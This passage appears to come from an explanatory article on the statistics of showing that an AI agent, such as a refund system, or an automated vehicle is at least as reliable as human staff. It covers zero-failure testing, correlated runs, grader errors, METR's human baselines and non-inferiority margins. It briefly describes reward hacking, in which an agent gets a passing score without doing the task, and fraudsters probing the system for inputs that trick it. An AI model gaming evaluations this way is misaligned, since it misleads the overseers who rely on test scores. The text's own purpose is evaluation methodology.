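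The starting confidence may be little more than optimism. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems that passed similar verification later turned out to be free of safety faults. Such a record may exist for nuclear plant protection systems, but for an AI refund agent it is likely to be short, and the supplier has a reason to describe it favourably. A researcher who revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem conceded in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 thread on a system safety mailing list, that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence beforehand. The retailer would do better to rely on the bank-account check, which it can inspect and test, than on a general belief that the AI system is good.

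### Ten runs of one task

Evaluators run each task several times to measure consistency, but these runs should not be counted as separate trials in the 3/*n* rule. Runs of the same task share the same wording, data and traps, so a system that succeeds on the first run will probably succeed on the rest. If 300 tasks run ten times each produce no failures, the results therefore don't support a claimed failure rate of 0.1% (3/3,000).

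Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks and 1 if they always agree. With *m* runs per task and *n* runs in all, the number of independent trials that would give an equally precise average is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.6, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 469 independent trials. Running each task 1,000 times would raise that only to about 500, whereas 200 extra tasks run once each would bring the total to 500 with far fewer runs.

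Correlations this high occur in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results from six runs per task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation would be about 0.67, and six runs of one task would give about as much information as 1.4 independent trials.

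If every run succeeds, the results contain no information about how failures cluster. The cautious choice is to set *r* to 1 and count tasks instead of runs, since repeated runs can't substitute for a wider range of cases. The 300 tasks then support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, which is ten times weaker than the claim suggested by the run count.

Failures can also cluster in live use. Pan and colleagues analysed how often Waymo's test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. The monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. An analysis that assumed independence found the rate falling by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Allowing for the extra variation raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the decline was no longer distinguishable from no change. Errors at a refund desk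 could cluster in the same way if one badly worded product page led to forty wrong decisions in a morning.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to include doubt about whether test results are independent. In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. A growing run of successes at first raises the confidence the assessor can justify, but eventually lowers it, because a very long perfect record begins to suggest that the test cases are too easy or that the tester is missing failures. In some of their scenarios, a few isolated failures leave the assessor with more confidence than none at all, because they are evidence against every test simply repeating the previous result.

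### When the grading is wrong

The people or software that judge whether each result is a failure also make mistakes. They can mark a correct result as a failure or miss a real failure, and these two mistakes have different effects.

Errors in a test limit how reliable a system can appear. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of cases, even a perfect system scores only 98%. METR gives this as a reason for not reporting time horizons at 99% reliability. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty or mislabelled. The zero-failure formula gives about the same number of tasks. If faulty tasks capped every model's score at 98%, METR would estimate every model's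 99% horizon as zero, however good the models were.

Missed failures make a system look more reliable than it is. If the grader catches only 80% of misdirected payments, a system that misdirects 1 in 5,000 will appear to misdirect 1 in 6,250. The retailer then needs about 18,700 clean cases instead of 14,978 to support the same claim. It also has to estimate the grader's catch rate, which it can do by planting misdirected payments among the test cases and counting how many the grader finds.

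A grader that is good enough for common errors may be useless for rare ones. Suppose it catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of correct decisions. If ordinary errors occur in 2% of cases, the measured rate would be about 2.1%, because the missed failures and false alarms almost cancel out. If misdirected payments occur in two of every 10,000 cases, the grader would also raise about 50 false alarms in those cases, and the measured rate would be about 26 times too high.

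People can fix most of this by rechecking the 50 or so flagged cases, but to find the missed failures they would have to go through the other 9,950. METR uses a similar process to look for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task properly. It flags suspicious runs by hand, with keyword searches and with language models, and several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores. This review is good at catching false alarms, but a reward hack that nobody flags still counts as a success.

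### When the cases change

All these calculations assume that each kind of case is as likely to appear in the test as in real use, as Salako and Zhao explain. The retailer can come close to this by sampling at random from last year's claims. If it writes its own test cases, it will tend to include the problems it has already thought of, and 14,978 such cases could miss the claims that cause trouble. METR asks for highly diverse tasks for the same reason.

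Changing the model requires new tests, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts only tests of the same software version as evidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new testing would be needed if some of the old evidence carried over. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and its developer then updates the software. To support the original claim, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death if an assessor is 99% confident that it is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is only 80% confident, the new version needs about 170 million, more than twice what the first version needed.

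Discarding the old record and starting again would take more than 69 million miles, because that figure depended on 90% confidence that the first version had met its design goal, and nobody has established that for the new one. A retailer whose supplier replaces the model every few months faces the same problem. Unless the retailer has good reason to believe that the new model is no worse at handling refunds, it should plan to repeat the full test, which is another reason to keep a large archive of refund claims that it can replay.

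Users can change their behavior even when the software stays the same. Last year's claims came from customers who knew that a clerk would read them. Once people learn that a machine decides within seconds, they may send more claims, attach less evidence, or reword a refused claim and try again. Replaying old claims can't show how the system handles these changes. The retailer could test this by running the system on live claims while clerks still approve each decision, though customers may behave differently again once the clerks are gone.

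Adversaries undermine the calculation most because they choose cases on purpose. A system that misdirects 1 in 5,000 randomly chosen claims may misdirect every claim containing a particular trick. A fraudster who sends 5,000 varied claims has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. Pan and colleagues recommend separate tests focused on hostile inputs and broken tools. Those tests can find weaknesses, but the share of hostile cases that succeed isn't a failure rate for ordinary use, and a clean result doesn't rule out tricks the testers never tried.

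The shortened test of the bank-account check has the same weakness. A check that misses 1 in 25 randomly chosen bad payments may miss every bad payment of one kind, and a fraudster can submit only that kind. Against fraud, the retailer needs a control it can verify for every possible input, such as a rule in the payment software that returns money only to the card used for the purchase.

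## Which human performance should the system be compared with?

The staff's 2% error rate is an average over everyone on the refund desk, and it leaves out anything that happens after a clerk decides. Suppose ten clerks each decide 1,000 claims a month. The best clerk makes 4 mistakes, seven make 10 each, and two make 63 each, for a total of 200. Most of the clerks get 1% wrong, half the average, because two people make nearly two-thirds of the mistakes.

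In the example so far, nobody checks the clerks' decisions before customers receive them. Suppose instead that a supervisor reviews every decision and catches three in four errors. The clerks still get 2% of claims wrong, but only 50 errors a month, or 0.5% of claims, reach customers. The retailer now has four possible human baselines for an AI system that gets 0.8% of claims wrong.

| Human baseline | Error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases | Is the system, with 80 errors, better? |
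|---|---|---|---|
| Average clerk | 2% | 200 | Yes |
| Competent clerk | 1% | 100 | Yes |
| Best clerk | 0.4% | 40 | No |
| Clerks and supervisor together | 0.5% | 50 | No |

The supplier could truthfully advertise that the system makes 60% fewer mistakes than the clerks, but customers would see 60% more mistakes than before if the retailer removed the supervisor along with the clerks.

The whole process is usually the right baseline for deciding whether to withdraw staff, because it is what customers would otherwise get. It is also harder to test against. If the supervisor catches misdirected payments at the same rate as other errors, these payments reach customers in 1 case in 20,000 instead of 1 in 5,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the system does no worse would take 59,914 cases without a failure, or six months of claims. The retailer could keep the supervisor to review the AI system's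 decisions, but the desk would then still have staff, and she might not catch a machine's mistakes as often as a clerk's.

A process also includes later corrections. Some customers complain after being wrongly refused a refund and get their money two weeks later. The retailer can count those cases as errors or leave them out, but it has to do the same for the staff and the system. It also has to compare them on the same kinds of claims, because managers often give the hardest disputes to the best clerk, whose raw error rate may then be higher than a beginner's.

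The competent clerk is a useful baseline when the existing process is poor, because the average is easier for the system to match if the retailer leaves its problems unfixed. If the retailer retrained the two weakest clerks to the standard of the other seven, the average error rate would fall to 0.9%, about half of what the system has to match now. The best clerk's record shows what is achievable, but one person can't decide 10,000 claims a month, so that record rarely describes what would happen without the system.

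### How METR uses human testers

METR's time horizons, usually reported for a 50% success rate, use human performance in another way, as the measure of how long a task is. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between a second and 30 hours. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to the results. It can be written as

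*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ),

where *p* is the agent's probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

When β equals 1, the odds of success are *h* / *t*, so doubling the length of a task halves them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, comes close to this pattern. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so the formula gives odds of about 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success, on a 15-minute task. Kwa and colleagues also put the model's 80% horizon at around 15 minutes.

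Because *h* is on the same scale as *t*, the horizon depends directly on the human times. If every tester had taken twice as long, every agent's horizon would have doubled without any agent getting better. The horizon therefore also depends on who the testers were and how METR combined their times.

For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years of relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the main set of tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than other testers. METR's own employees timed themselves on the shortest tasks, which take less than a minute.

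These people were skilled, but they were new to each task and had only the written instructions and the files provided. An employee who maintains a program remembers its past bugs, knows where to look in the code and knows whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. When METR gave contractors a few jobs from its own software projects, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If that ratio held more widely, a task that takes a contractor one hour would take a maintainer about 3 to 12 minutes.

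METR therefore recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. The agents lacked the context too, so the comparison is fair in that sense, but an employer deciding whether to replace experienced staff needs to know how those staff perform. At the refund desk, METR's testers would be like capable temporary workers who have the refund policy but don't know that one brand of kettle always comes back with the same fault.

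### Failed attempts and averages

Kwa and colleagues report that METR's testers succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks (51%). Elsewhere, they give the same 286 successes from about 460 attempts at the main set of tasks alone (62%). METR calculated task lengths from the successes only. In January 2026, it explained that testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. It acknowledged that its estimates would have been higher if it had treated someone giving up after X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours.

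Suppose three people try a task. One finishes in an hour, another in four hours, and the third gives up after eight. METR would drop the third person and take the geometric mean of the other two times, which is the square root of 1 × 4, or 2 hours, compared with an arithmetic mean of 2.5 hours. If the third person would eventually have finished, the geometric mean of all three times would be at least about 3.2 hours (the cube root of 1 × 4 × 8).

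A geometric mean is less affected by one very slow tester than an arithmetic mean. It also suits a curve in which doubling a task's length has the same effect on the odds of success whether the task takes minutes or hours. METR estimates that arithmetic means would make its averages about 25% higher, the same difference as in this example. Both averages are valid, but for different purposes. A company estimating how many hours of wages an agent would save needs the arithmetic mean, because it pays for slow days in full.

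Two of METR's choices, dropping failures and using the geometric mean, make the agents look worse by shortening the human times, and so the horizons. Using testers without context has the opposite effect. METR also says that top engineers, such as employees of AI laboratories, would have been faster than its testers. Nobody has shown that these effects cancel out. They matter less for METR's main purpose, which is to track how fast horizons grow, because an error that lengthens every task's human time by the same proportion leaves the growth rate unchanged. Such an error would still distort a company's comparison of one agent with its own staff.

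### Comparing success rates instead of times

A 50% time horizon does not show whether an agent is more reliable than a person, because the 50% is a fixed level and people also fail more often on longer tasks. In early 2026 an independent analyst compared the agents with METR's testers directly, using METR's fitted curves for both. For an agent, the logarithm of the odds of success is

*a* − *b* log₂ *t*,

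with *t* in minutes. The testers have a line of the same form, with values *a*ₕ and *b*ₕ. The lines cross where

log₂ *t* = (*a* − *a*ₕ) / (*b* − *b*ₕ).

If the agent does better than the testers on short tasks but its success falls faster with task length, it is more reliable than they are up to the crossing point and less reliable beyond it. GPT-5 had *a* = 4.1 and *b* = 0.58, while the testers had *a* = 2.55 and *b* = 0.39. The unrounded values put the crossing point at 269 minutes, or about four and a half hours. By METR's usual measure, the 50% horizon was 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 98 minutes for the testers.

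The method is unreliable when the two lines are nearly parallel, because *b* − *b*ₕ is then close to zero. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, *b* was about 0.40, almost the same as the testers' value. The calculated crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The analyst warned against taking this number literally, since METR's longest tasks take hours and both curves predict almost no successes at the crossing point.

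The analyst then tried a stronger human baseline. On METR's curve, its testers have a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task, but METR considers their success rates weak evidence because it thinks they were not properly motivated. If people with better incentives succeeded at 50% of tasks of that length, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 would fall to 35.9 minutes.

Whether the same agent is better than people at everything METR tests or only at short tasks therefore depends on the human success rate, which nobody has measured well. METR could reasonably ignore failed attempts when it estimated how long tasks take, but a comparison of success rates has to count them. If many testers failed for irrelevant reasons, that comparison makes the agents look better than they are. The retailer would have the same problem if it tested clerks who had no reason to care about the outcome.

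### The careful and competent driver

British law compares driverless vehicles with good drivers rather than average ones. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles. These principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

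An average driver baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, while a careful and competent driver baseline excludes them. In the refund example, the equivalent would be a clerk who knows the policy, follows it and isn't rushed. This baseline doesn't become easier to meet when the workforce gets worse. But it has no error rate until someone decides which people meet the description and measures how often they make errors.

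The Law Commissions, which reviewed the law before the Act, considered three standards: matching a competent and careful driver, matching a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and being safer overall than the average driver. The people they consulted agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed on how much safer. In its June 2026 consultation, *Automated vehicles*, the government proposed making the careful and competent driver the minimum standard. It argued that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could already reduce harm.

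The draft statement describes how this driver behaves instead of setting a crash rate. Its ten principles cover matters such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government rejected a numerical target partly because British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets one, crash risk varies between roads, and some police records are unreliable. It also said that crash figures arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle.

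The objection about trial size is sound, because Kalra and Paddock calculated that a trial would need to cover hundreds of millions of miles. But the government also assumes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers overall. A vehicle could pass every behavioural test and still have a rare fault that no examiner triggers. The Secretary of State must report on the vehicles' performance each year, which may reveal such a fault, but only after the vehicles are on the road.

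Developers may still use numbers as evidence. If a developer compares its vehicle with human drivers, the draft requires data that come from comparable places and circumstances and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. Ordinary crash statistics cover all drivers, so a developer would have to separate out this group. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping systems, under which a careful and competent driver is one who would qualify to train as a driving examiner. An assessor could recruit such people and measure how they drive.

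### What the public took the phrase to mean

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) tested the phrase on 84 people. Researchers held six workshops, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of three areas: the city of Leicester, the smaller city of Stirling, and the villages around Acle in rural Norfolk. Participants heard from experts, discussed road casualties, sorted driving scenarios and considered what evidence of safety they would trust, and they filled in surveys before and after.

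The share of participants who thought the benchmark was reasonable rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards, while the share who were unsure fell from 45% to 17%. The researchers acknowledge that the sample did not represent the country. The organisers had shown participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving above average driving, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it to mean better than average. The increase therefore reflects people's response to an explanation as much as their opinion of the Act's wording.

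Without that explanation, participants disagreed about which drivers the phrase describes. Some non-drivers in Stirling thought it meant the top 5% of drivers, while one thought half of all drivers qualified. Most participants in the driver groups believed most drivers were careful and competent, but none of the Leicester non-drivers did. Several people found the phrase vague, and others wanted to add words such as "considerate" or "experienced". Participants generally described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, which supports the draft's approach.

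The researchers recommend criteria that would equate the benchmark with "only the standard of the very best drivers". The government's consultation claims only that a careful and competent driver is better than average. These baselines are as far apart as the best clerk at a refund desk and a competent one. If the government seeks public support on the basis of the stricter standard, it will disappoint people by authorising vehicles under the weaker one.

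The standard is not yet in force. The technology trade body techUK supported the draft in October 2026 but asked for more guidance on applying it (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*). The Department still has to analyse the responses, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement. Until it takes effect, the Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act.

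### What a baseline report needs

Anyone who relies on a human baseline needs to know how many people took part, how qualified they were, how the organisers recruited them, what conditions they worked under and how uncertain the result is, because each of these can change the outcome of the comparison.

The number of people tested matters for each kind of task as well as in total. Although METR's paper draws on more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours, 21 of its 169 task times are the researchers' estimates, because those tasks had no usable human times. METR has since said that most of its longer tasks lack human baselines. The longer tasks matter most for recent agents, which complete nearly all the short ones.

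A human baseline depends on the qualifications of the people tested and how they were recruited. If the retailer asks for volunteers to have their work audited, and the two weakest clerks don't volunteer, it will measure an error rate of 0.9% instead of 2%. If it tests trainees because they are easiest to spare, the system will have an easier target than the desk's usual performance. Readers can't detect either problem from a report that says only "human performance: 98%".

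The relevant conditions include the time allowed, the tools, the pay and whether people knew someone was watching. METR's speed bonus made sense for measuring time, but a clerk with the same incentive might make more mistakes. The best evidence of how the refund desk performs is its ordinary work, with the usual interruptions and the supervisor's check in place. If the retailer wants to know what competent clerks can do, it should measure that separately and label it accordingly.

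The human error rate is uncertain, just as the system's is. If auditors recheck 1,000 of the clerks' decisions, chosen at random, and find 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, so a system that gets 1.5% wrong could be better or worse than the clerks. Some clerks make far more mistakes than others, so the retailer should sample decisions from all ten. Sampling 1,000 decisions from only two clerks would give a poor estimate of the whole desk's error rate, however precisely it measured those two.

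METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It calculates such intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the agents' attempts. Resampling cannot show how the horizon would change if the human times came from experienced maintainers instead of contractors. METR would have to time maintainers to find that out.

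The retailer also needs to judge the clerks and the system against the same set of correct answers. Auditors should decide each claim from the file, without seeing the earlier decision or knowing whether a clerk or the system made it. If they see a clerk's decision first, they may agree with it too readily and make the staff look better than they are. The retailer should also report how often two auditors disagree. If they disagree on 3% of claims, the retailer can't yet tell a 2% error rate from a 1% one, and it needs to clarify the refund policy before comparing the system with the clerks.

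## How large a margin against the human process is acceptable?

Suppose the audit confirms that the refund staff get 2% of claims wrong, and that the AI system does about as well. The retailer still has to decide how much higher an error rate it will accept from the system, which is called the non-inferiority margin. A system that gets 2.1% wrong makes ten more mistakes a month, which few customers would notice, while one that gets 4% wrong doubles the total. The retailer sets the margin somewhere between these two increases, and its choice determines how long the test takes and how much worse the service could be if the system passes.

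### Better, equivalent or not much worse

A superiority test is meant to show that the system makes fewer errors than the staff. An equivalence test is meant to show that the two error rates differ by less than the margin in either direction. A non-inferiority test is meant to show only that the system's error rate exceeds the staff's by less than the margin, if at all. This suits the refund desk, which has no reason to reject a system for making far fewer errors than the staff.

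All three tests use a confidence interval for the difference between the error rates, here the system's rate minus the staff's. With a margin of 1 percentage point, some possible results are:

| 95% interval for the difference, in points | Superior? | Equivalent? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| −1.5 to +0.4 | No | No | Yes |
| +0.2 to +0.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
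| −1.3 to +5.3 | No | No | No |

The last row shows the result if the retailer checked 200 claims from each side and found 4 staff errors and 8 system errors. The interval includes zero, so a supplier could truthfully report "no significant difference from human staff". But the interval also includes the possibility that the system is 5 points worse. A small enough test will find no significant difference between almost any two things, so this result is not evidence that the system is as accurate as staff.

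The third row shows the reverse case, a system that is demonstrably worse than the staff but still passes. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a commercial detector of AI-generated speech. Most of the researchers worked for the company that sells it. They tested 10,240 recordings and called two groups of speakers equivalent if the whole 99% interval for the difference in accuracy lay within 2 percentage points of zero. Accuracy was 98.7% for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% for those from the west, and the interval for the difference ran from 0.3 to 1.7 points. The groups therefore count as equivalent, although the difference is statistically significant and the detector made about 75% more errors on western speakers.

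Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove a difference either. Müller and colleagues split 2,560 recordings of real speech at random into two halves, and the halves failed the test because 1,280 recordings each were too few to bring the interval inside the margin.

To state the non-inferiority test exactly, let *p*ₛ be the system's true error rate, *p*ₕ the staff's, and δ the margin. The test starts from the assumption that the system is too much worse, and the retailer needs evidence to reject it:

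- Null hypothesis: *p*ₛ − *p*ₕ ≥ δ
- Alternative: *p*ₛ − *p*ₕ < δ

If each side decides *n* claims, the upper end of the 95% interval is

(observed *p*ₛ − observed *p*ₕ) + 1.96 × √{[*p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) + *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)] / *n*},

with the observed rates used under the root as well. The retailer declares the system non-inferior only if this upper end is below δ. Statisticians call this a one-sided 2.5% test, because a system that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing.

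### What a one-point margin costs and allows

The retailer also wants a good system to pass. If it asks for 80% power, meaning that a system exactly as accurate as the staff should pass four times in five, each side has to decide about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) + *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)] / δ²

claims. The 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With both error rates at 2% and a margin of 1 point, this is 7.85 × 0.0392 / 0.01², or about 3,080 claims per side. Halving the margin quadruples the number to about 12,300.

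These figures assume that the system's true error rate equals the staff's. If it is 2.3% instead, only 0.7 percentage points of the margin remain, and the test needs about 6,740 claims per side. At 1.5%, the test needs only about 1,200 per side. Improving the system can therefore be cheaper than enlarging the test.

The retailer can also run the test with fewer claims by having the staff and the system decide the same ones. Both will tend to get the hardest claims wrong, and those shared errors cancel out of the comparison. The number of claims needed then depends on the share that exactly one side gets wrong. If half of each side's errors fall on the same claims, that share is 2%, and about 1,570 claims are enough, each decided twice.

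Suppose the retailer uses separate samples of 3,080 claims for the staff and the system, and the staff get 62 wrong. The system passes with 70 errors, because the upper end of the interval is then 0.98 points, and fails with 71. A pass means that the system is probably less than 1 point worse than the staff. If the staff's true error rate is 2%, the system's could still be close to 3%, which would mean nearly 100 more wrong decisions a month.

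A system that bad would rarely pass, but systems with smaller losses would pass more often. One with a true error rate of 2.5%, which makes 50 more mistakes a month, has about a 26% chance of passing. With 20,000 claims per side, that chance rises to about 92%, because the larger test can show more reliably that the loss is within the margin the retailer has accepted. A larger test therefore doesn't protect customers from losses within that margin.

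### Pricing the extra errors

The most direct way to justify a margin is to work out what the extra errors would cost and ask whether the people affected would accept that. Suppose a retailer handles 10,000 cases a month and an ordinary error costs a customer $20. Each additional percentage point of errors would cost customers $2,000 a month, so if the retailer decides that they may lose at most another $1,000, the margin is half a point.

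Medical trials use non-inferiority tests because a new treatment often has another advantage, such as a lower dose or fewer side effects, for which patients might give up a little effectiveness. Müller and colleagues list three examples. CAP-IT, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin in children with pneumonia, allowed the share who needed antibiotics again to rise by up to 8 percentage points. SECOND-LINE, a trial of HIV drugs, allowed a 12-point difference in the share of patients whose virus was suppressed. AMPLIFY, which compared treatments for blood clots, measured how many patients had another clot or died, and allowed a difference of only 3.5 points.

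The paper cites these trials to show that its own margin of 2 points is strict. The comparison is weak because a margin in points means little without the rate it is added to and the harm it measures. The speech detector is wrong on 1.7% of recordings overall, so a 2-point margin would allow one group of speakers to have more than double the error rate of another.

Customers seeking refunds may accept a few more errors if they get decisions in minutes instead of days, but not just so the retailer can save on wages. A regulator that wanted driverless cars to be clearly safer than human drivers could set a margin below zero.

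Misdirected money and data again need separate treatment. Adding a full percentage point to the staff's rate of 1 in 5,000 would allow 102 such failures a month instead of two. Testing even a margin that let the rate double would take about 78,500 claims each from the system and the staff. With no margin, a system exactly as good as the staff would almost always fail, because the test would require proof that it was better. The retailer is better off keeping its fixed limit here, which it can test with 14,978 cases and no comparison group.

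### Keeping part of the benefit

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on non-inferiority trials bases the margin on the benefit of the existing treatment. If a trial compares a new drug with an old one without a placebo group, a new drug that does nothing could pass if the margin is wide enough. The guidance therefore calls for two quantities. The first, M1, is the benefit over a placebo that the old drug can be relied on to provide, which researchers estimate cautiously from earlier trials. The second, M2, is the largest loss of that benefit that doctors would accept. M2 can't exceed M1 and is often set at half of M1.

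At the refund desk, the equivalent of a placebo is a rule that needs no judgement, such as paying every claim. Suppose that rule would get 8% of claims wrong. The staff get 2% wrong, so their judgement prevents errors on 6% of claims. Requiring the AI system to keep half of that benefit would give a margin of 3 percentage points and allow 300 more wrong decisions a month, which is hard to defend. Requiring it to keep 90% would give a margin of 0.6 points.

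The method is more useful as a check on a margin the retailer has chosen another way. A shop with fewer dishonest customers might get only 2.8% of claims wrong by paying them all. If its staff also get 2% wrong, a margin of 1 percentage point would allow the shop to replace them with software that approves every claim.

M1 also has to describe present conditions. An antibiotic may work less well than it did in the original trials because bacteria have become resistant, and researchers who rely on the old figure will set too wide a margin. The retailer's 8% would also go out of date if the share of false claims changed.

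### Disagreement among experts

Where experts disagree about the right answer, a system could be required to stay within the range of their disagreement. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing of Automated Neonatal Seizure Detection* (Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues, 2025) examines ways of doing this for software that looks for seizures in recordings of newborn babies' brain activity, where the experts' own markings are the only answer key.

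The test they recommend uses Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several people that is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The evaluator resamples the recordings many times, calculates the experts' kappa for each sample, and sets the margin as the distance from the average of those values down to their 2.5th percentile. The evaluator then replaces each expert in turn with the software and measures the average change in kappa. The software passes if the 5th percentile of that change is no further below zero than the margin.

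Kljajic and colleagues applied the test to a detector published in 2019, using three experts' markings of recordings from 79 babies. The detector failed because the 5th percentile of the change was a fall of 0.176, which exceeded the margin of 0.077. An earlier study had reported that the detector was non-inferior under a different criterion. It also passed one of the other tests in the comparison, which checks whether the software agrees with the experts' majority view about as well as the experts agree with each other.

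To compare the tests, the researchers simulated groups of 30 raters, some accurate and some not, and counted how often each test passed the accurate ones. The recommended test scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on a weighted scale. A more lenient version, which requires the software to do as well as at least one expert, scored about 0.66, almost the same as a test that passes every rater. At the refund desk, the lenient version would require a system to match only the worst clerk, who gets 6.3% of claims wrong.

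Even the recommended margin depends on the number of recordings as well as on disagreement. Resampling produces a wider spread when there are fewer recordings, so a study of 20 babies would have roughly twice the margin of a study of 80, even if the experts disagreed just as often. A more basic objection is that disagreement may show how precisely anyone can identify an error, but not how many additional errors a patient or customer should put up with. For example, a desk whose clerks are inconsistent because it is poorly managed would get a generous margin.

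### Margins taken from measurement noise

Some evaluators base the margin entirely on how much the baseline's score varies when they repeat the test. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Operon-S1*, describe a company's controller that makes small decisions for an AI agent doing biology tasks, such as when to stop a long computation. They compared the agent with and without the controller, so their baseline was software and not people, but an evaluator could apply the same formula to a human baseline:

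margin = 2.8σ / √*R*.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the baseline's average score from one round of testing to the next, and *R* is the number of rounds. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the same two numbers that set the refund desk's sample size. In a sample-size calculation, it helps find the smallest difference that a test is likely to detect. Hou and colleagues say openly that they use this difference as a margin. The margin therefore depends on the test's precision and involves no decision about how much loss is acceptable.

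On protocolqa2, a set of 125 questions about failed laboratory procedures, the baseline's score varied by 2.1 points between rounds, which gave a margin of about 2.6 points. One version of the controller passed even though its interval extended to a loss of 2.4 points. On SeqQA, a set of 600 questions about genetic sequences, the baseline varied by only 0.1 points and the margin was 0.23 points. A control version that never intervened in the agent's work scored slightly higher than the baseline but failed because its interval extended to a loss of 0.5 points.

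Noise can help a system pass, but it can also make passing harder by widening the confidence interval. On a benchmark with only 50 tasks, every version failed, including the control. With a fixed margin, noise makes it harder for a good system to pass, whereas a margin based on noise grows to compensate. However, a noise-based margin also rewards less testing, because fewer baseline rounds produce a larger margin. The protocolqa2 margin came from five baseline rounds, and with two rounds and the same variation it would have been about 4.2 points.

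Suppose the retailer estimates its refund desk staff's error rate from two audits of 1,000 claims each. Chance alone would make the results vary by about 0.44 points, so the formula would give a margin of roughly 0.9 points. If the retailer audited only 250 claims each time, the margin would be about 1.75 points. The formula would therefore let the retailer replace its staff with a worse system because it had audited fewer claims.

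Careless grading can have a similar effect even when the margin is fixed. Suppose the system gets 3% of claims wrong and the staff 2%, but the auditors miss half of all errors on both sides. They will find error rates of about 1.5% and 1%, so a true difference of one percentage point will look like half a point. In a test with 3,080 claims per side, this raises the system's chance of passing from 2.5% to about 42%. Carelessness tends to hide a real improvement in a superiority trial and a real loss in a non-inferiority trial, which is another reason to measure the share of errors the auditors catch.

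### Three replacements later

A margin that seems reasonable for one replacement may be too large if the retailer uses it repeatedly. Suppose the staff get 2% of claims wrong, and the first AI system passes with 3%. A year later, the supplier offers a cheaper model, and the retailer compares it with the system now in use. The new model passes with 4%, and the model that later replaces it passes with 5%. Each replacement was only 1 point worse than the one before, but customers now face 500 wrong decisions a month instead of 200. Drug researchers call this problem biocreep.

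Three full-point losses in a row are unlikely, because each has only a small chance of passing the test. Three half-point losses are more plausible, especially if the tests are large, and would raise the error rate to 3.5%. The margin allows the error rate to rise, but it may also fall, since new models are often better.

The retailer can prevent the decline by comparing every new system with the original staff and allowing a single margin of 1 point. But the staff have left, and their 2% applied to the claims of that time. If the retailer's archive of old claims includes the staff's decisions and the audited answers, the retailer can still make the comparison until the mix of claims changes. It could also keep a few clerks and send them 260 randomly chosen claims a month. After a year it would have about 3,120 human decisions, just enough for a new comparison with a one-point margin. This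 would keep the human baseline current but leave 2.6% of the work unautomated.

### Two trials in breast screening

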